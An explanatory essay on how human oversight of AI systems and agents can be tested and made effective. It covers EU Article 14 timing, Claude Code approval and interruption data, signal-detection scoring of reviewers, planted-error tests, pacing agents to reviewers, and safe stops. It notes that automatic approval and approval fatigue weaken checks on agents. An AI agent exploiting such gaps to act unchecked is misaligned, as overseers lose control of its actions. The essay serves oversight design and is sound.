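A company could easily reduce the article to a checklist covering the reviewer's training, their knowledge of automation bias and the presence of a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation could tick every item and still have ineffective oversight. The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period and count the errors they catch. That is expensive, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test as staff and software change. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also judges oversight by results,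 calling it effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. The EU had planned to apply it from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new rules, as long as its design does not change significantly.

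Article 14 will not apply directly to cars and some other Annex I products. The EU intends instead to write corresponding requirements into the laws on those products.

### How people review AI output and approve agents' actions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, as a Level 3 driver does. In error detection, the person has to notice a bad output and decide whether to override it, which is closer to supervising a Level 2 car. Synergy also requires the person to leave good outputs alone, so that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

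Evidence on error detection is mixed. Gaube and colleagues cite studies, the latest from 2025, in which overseers missed inaccurate outputs, failed to intervene effectively or introduced errors and biases of their own. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which people caught a system's errors, and work suggesting that practice with deliberate errors helps, but they report that training and similar measures have inconsistent benefits. These findings do not support a single figure for how often overseers catch AI errors.

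There is much more data on how people supervise AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt Claude while it is working.

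| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions so far) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that these users catch as many errors as before. Suppose 15 of every 100 turns go wrong. A new user might stop eight of them at the approval prompt and another five by interrupting, 13 in all. An experienced user who approves everything automatically might catch only nine, all by interrupting. The interruption rate would have risen from 5% to 9% while the number of errors caught fell from 13 to nine. To tell whether experienced users catch as many errors, Anthropic would need to know how many turns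 required an interruption. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Many interruptions are not responses to errors. Across all users, 32% of interruptions provided missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to provide context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

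Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions that agents took through its public programming interface. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, with the share falling from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to make these classifications, and it could not see every safeguard its customers had. It also sells the agents whose oversight it was assessing.

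Asking for more approvals does not necessarily produce more checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The software developer Simon Willison thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as 93%. That rate alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of proposed actions if 93% were sound.

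### Check performance as well as presence

The first lesson from driver monitoring is to check whether overseers catch errors, because their presence and clicks are weak evidence that they do. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to analyse error detection in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell errors from sound outputs) from response bias (how readily they report an error when they suspect one).

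In the invented example below, each reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors flagged (of 100) | Sound outputs flagged (of 900) | Outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 84% |
| B | 90 | 270 | 64% |
| C | 16 | 144 | 84% |

A common measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Reviewer A flags 70% of errors and 10% of sound outputs, which gives 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. Reviewer B flags 90% and 30%, which also gives 1.8. The two are equally able to tell errors from sound outputs, but B flags outputs more readily. Reviewer C flags 16% of errors and 16% of sound outputs, so C's sensitivity is zero. If 10% of outputs are errors, A and C both approve 84% of outputs, and a log of approvals cannot distinguish them.

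To tell them apart, the organisation has to know which outputs were wrong. It can arrange this by planting errors, as many airports do in baggage screening with a technique called threat image projection.

1. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
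3. The system reveals at once whether it had planted an item. If so, the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself.
4. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each planted item.

In the EU, screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold must have additional training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from lucky ones. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, reached 0.7 after about 100 planted items, provided the items were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Only 2.9% of bags at the airport contained a planted item, so a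 screener had to examine about 3,450 bags to see 100.

A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for an individual. Making a test k times as long raises its reliability from r to kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). A screener with a reliability of 0.7 at 100 items would therefore need about 170 items to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9.

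The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Most checks on drivers lack this kind of evidence, which compares the proxy with performance on the actual task. Earlier evidence was weaker. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

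Planted items can look artificial, as when a bomb lies at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is neatly aligned. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners, drawing on 600 images from the airport's own system. Odd alignment affected about one image in six and made the item easier to detect. Screeners at the airport missed 11.7% of planted items, and Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that they would have missed 12.8% without this clue. Odd alignment therefore makes screeners look slightly better than they are.

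A more serious limitation is that the usual version records only hits and misses. A screener who flagged every bag would score 100%, so the hit rate alone cannot distinguish skill at detecting threats from a tendency to flag bags. Systems that show complete images of bags, some with threats and some without, can also measure false alarms.

The bank could use the same method by planting known errors in 3% of its loan files. A reviewer who handles 30 files a day would need about 111 working days to see 100 planted errors, and by then the bank might have replaced the AI. Pooling results across reviewers would be much quicker, but it would assess the review process rather than each reviewer. The bank would also have to keep planted errors from affecting customers, which it can do by correcting each file as soon as the reviewer responds.

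Planting errors also gives reviewers practice, feedback and a reason to keep looking, which helps because people are worse at finding things that are rare. This method suits AI oversight better than driving, since a car cannot stage a stationary lorry on a motorway to see whether its driver brakes. But an organisation can plant only errors it has thought of, so a reviewer who finds every wrong income figure may still miss a kind of mistake that nobody at the bank has foreseen.

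### Limit autonomy to what the overseer can follow

An organisation could apply the idea behind Euro NCAP's balance rule to an AI agent by letting the agent work only as fast as its overseer can check. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 lines of code an hour and a reviewer can properly read 400 in that time. After an eight-hour day, 12,800 lines remain unread. The organisation could hold back further changes until the backlog falls to an hour's reading.

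In airports, EU rules instead limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection. The CASRA (2018) newsletter, from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection of planted items began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. But *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. The 20-minute limit is therefore a precaution, and a limit for people who review AI output would have even less evidence behind it.

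In Anthropic's data, humans were less involved in complex tasks, the opposite of what this lesson recommends. The company points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and argues that overseers need only be able to intervene when it matters. Overseers don't need to approve every action, but they do need to know when to intervene. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who spends that time in a meeting can stop Claude Code but won't know whether they should.

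Limiting autonomy can also do harm when the AI is better at the task than its overseer. Suppose an AI gets 2% of decisions wrong, and its reviewer catches half of these errors but wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions. Review then raises the error rate from 2% to 3.94%, made up of 1% from missed errors and 2.94% from wrong reversals. Before slowing an AI down to match its overseer, an organisation should test whether the overseer's decisions improve the results.

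### Provide a safe stop when nobody responds

The stop button in Article 14 works only if somebody presses it, whereas a car's minimum risk manoeuvre under Regulation 157 can start because the driver has not responded. An agent that needs approval before each action has a safeguard similar to the car's, since it waits if nobody approves. Automatic approval removes that safeguard. Some organisations might even treat silence as consent, for instance by letting an agent send a payment unless somebody objects within a day, which is the opposite of how Regulation 157 treats an unresponsive driver.

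Agents can also stop on their own to ask for help, which resembles a transition demand. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its requests increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. An agent that has not noticed its mistake will not ask for help with it, just as an assisted car will not warn the driver about an obstacle it has not detected.

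An AI agent is easiest to stop safely when its actions are reversible. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, but few enough that organisations could require the agent to wait for explicit approval before each one, however long that takes.

The comparison with cars partly fails here, because an agent may have no safe place to stop, as a car has on the hard shoulder. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable, even if it could have reversed each step. Engineers can sometimes solve this by designing the transfer so that it either finishes or cancels entirely. A system that continuously balances a power grid can't stop unless another controller takes over. Deciding which tasks to give an agent therefore includes working out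 how it could stop safely, which may not be possible for some tasks.

### Record what the overseer could have known

When an AI decision causes harm, a logged approval shows only who clicked. To judge whether that person deserves blame, investigators also need to know what the screen showed, how long the reviewer had, how many other cases were waiting and whether an objection would have changed anything. These details bear on the reviewer's epistemic access and causal power.

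*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. People can be wrong about their own influence, but these feelings still suggest that a record should include the options open to the overseer as well as the one they took.

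Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A fuller record could expose this by showing, for example, that a reviewer had 12 seconds per case or that nobody acted on their last 50 objections. The record would protect reviewers from becoming a moral crumple zone only if the organisation also recorded its own decisions, such as how many cases it assigned to each person.

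However, recording can change behaviour for the worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone when they doubt they could justify changing it. An organisation could reduce this pressure by collecting the same information for approvals and overrides. Even a complete record of what appeared on the screen does not show whether the reviewer could have understood it.

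### Where the comparison with driving fails

Research on takeover times has little bearing on most document review, because a driver may have two seconds to respond to a hazard while a loan reviewer may have two days. Reviewers with time can ask a colleague, check other records or postpone the decision. Organisations can also add what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which someone studies many decisions over days or weeks. That person might notice that the AI rejects one group of applicants unusually often, which nobody could tell from a single file.

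The harder difference is in what the person understands. A driver who sees a stationary lorry knows what it is and why it matters, but someone reviewing a long computer program can look straight at the faulty line and not recognise the fault. Paying closer attention won't help if they lack the knowledge, so a check on attention is even weaker evidence of control for an AI overseer than for a driver. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform human experts, then ask those same experts to oversee it.

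It can also be unclear what counts as an error. People agree on whether a car hit a lorry, but they may disagree about whether a loan decision was unfair. Langer and colleagues say that anyone applying signal detection theory to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer's measured sensitivity could then be high by one standard and low by another.

Finally, a driver supervises one car, while one person may oversee many agents. Suppose each agent needs its overseer 5% of the time, independently of the others. With 20 agents, two or more would need help at the same moment about 26% of the time. If they all run the same model, a single fault could affect many of them at once, so more of them would need help at the same time. Monitoring the overseer's attention would not reveal this problem, because the overseer could be fully attentive to one agent while another waited.
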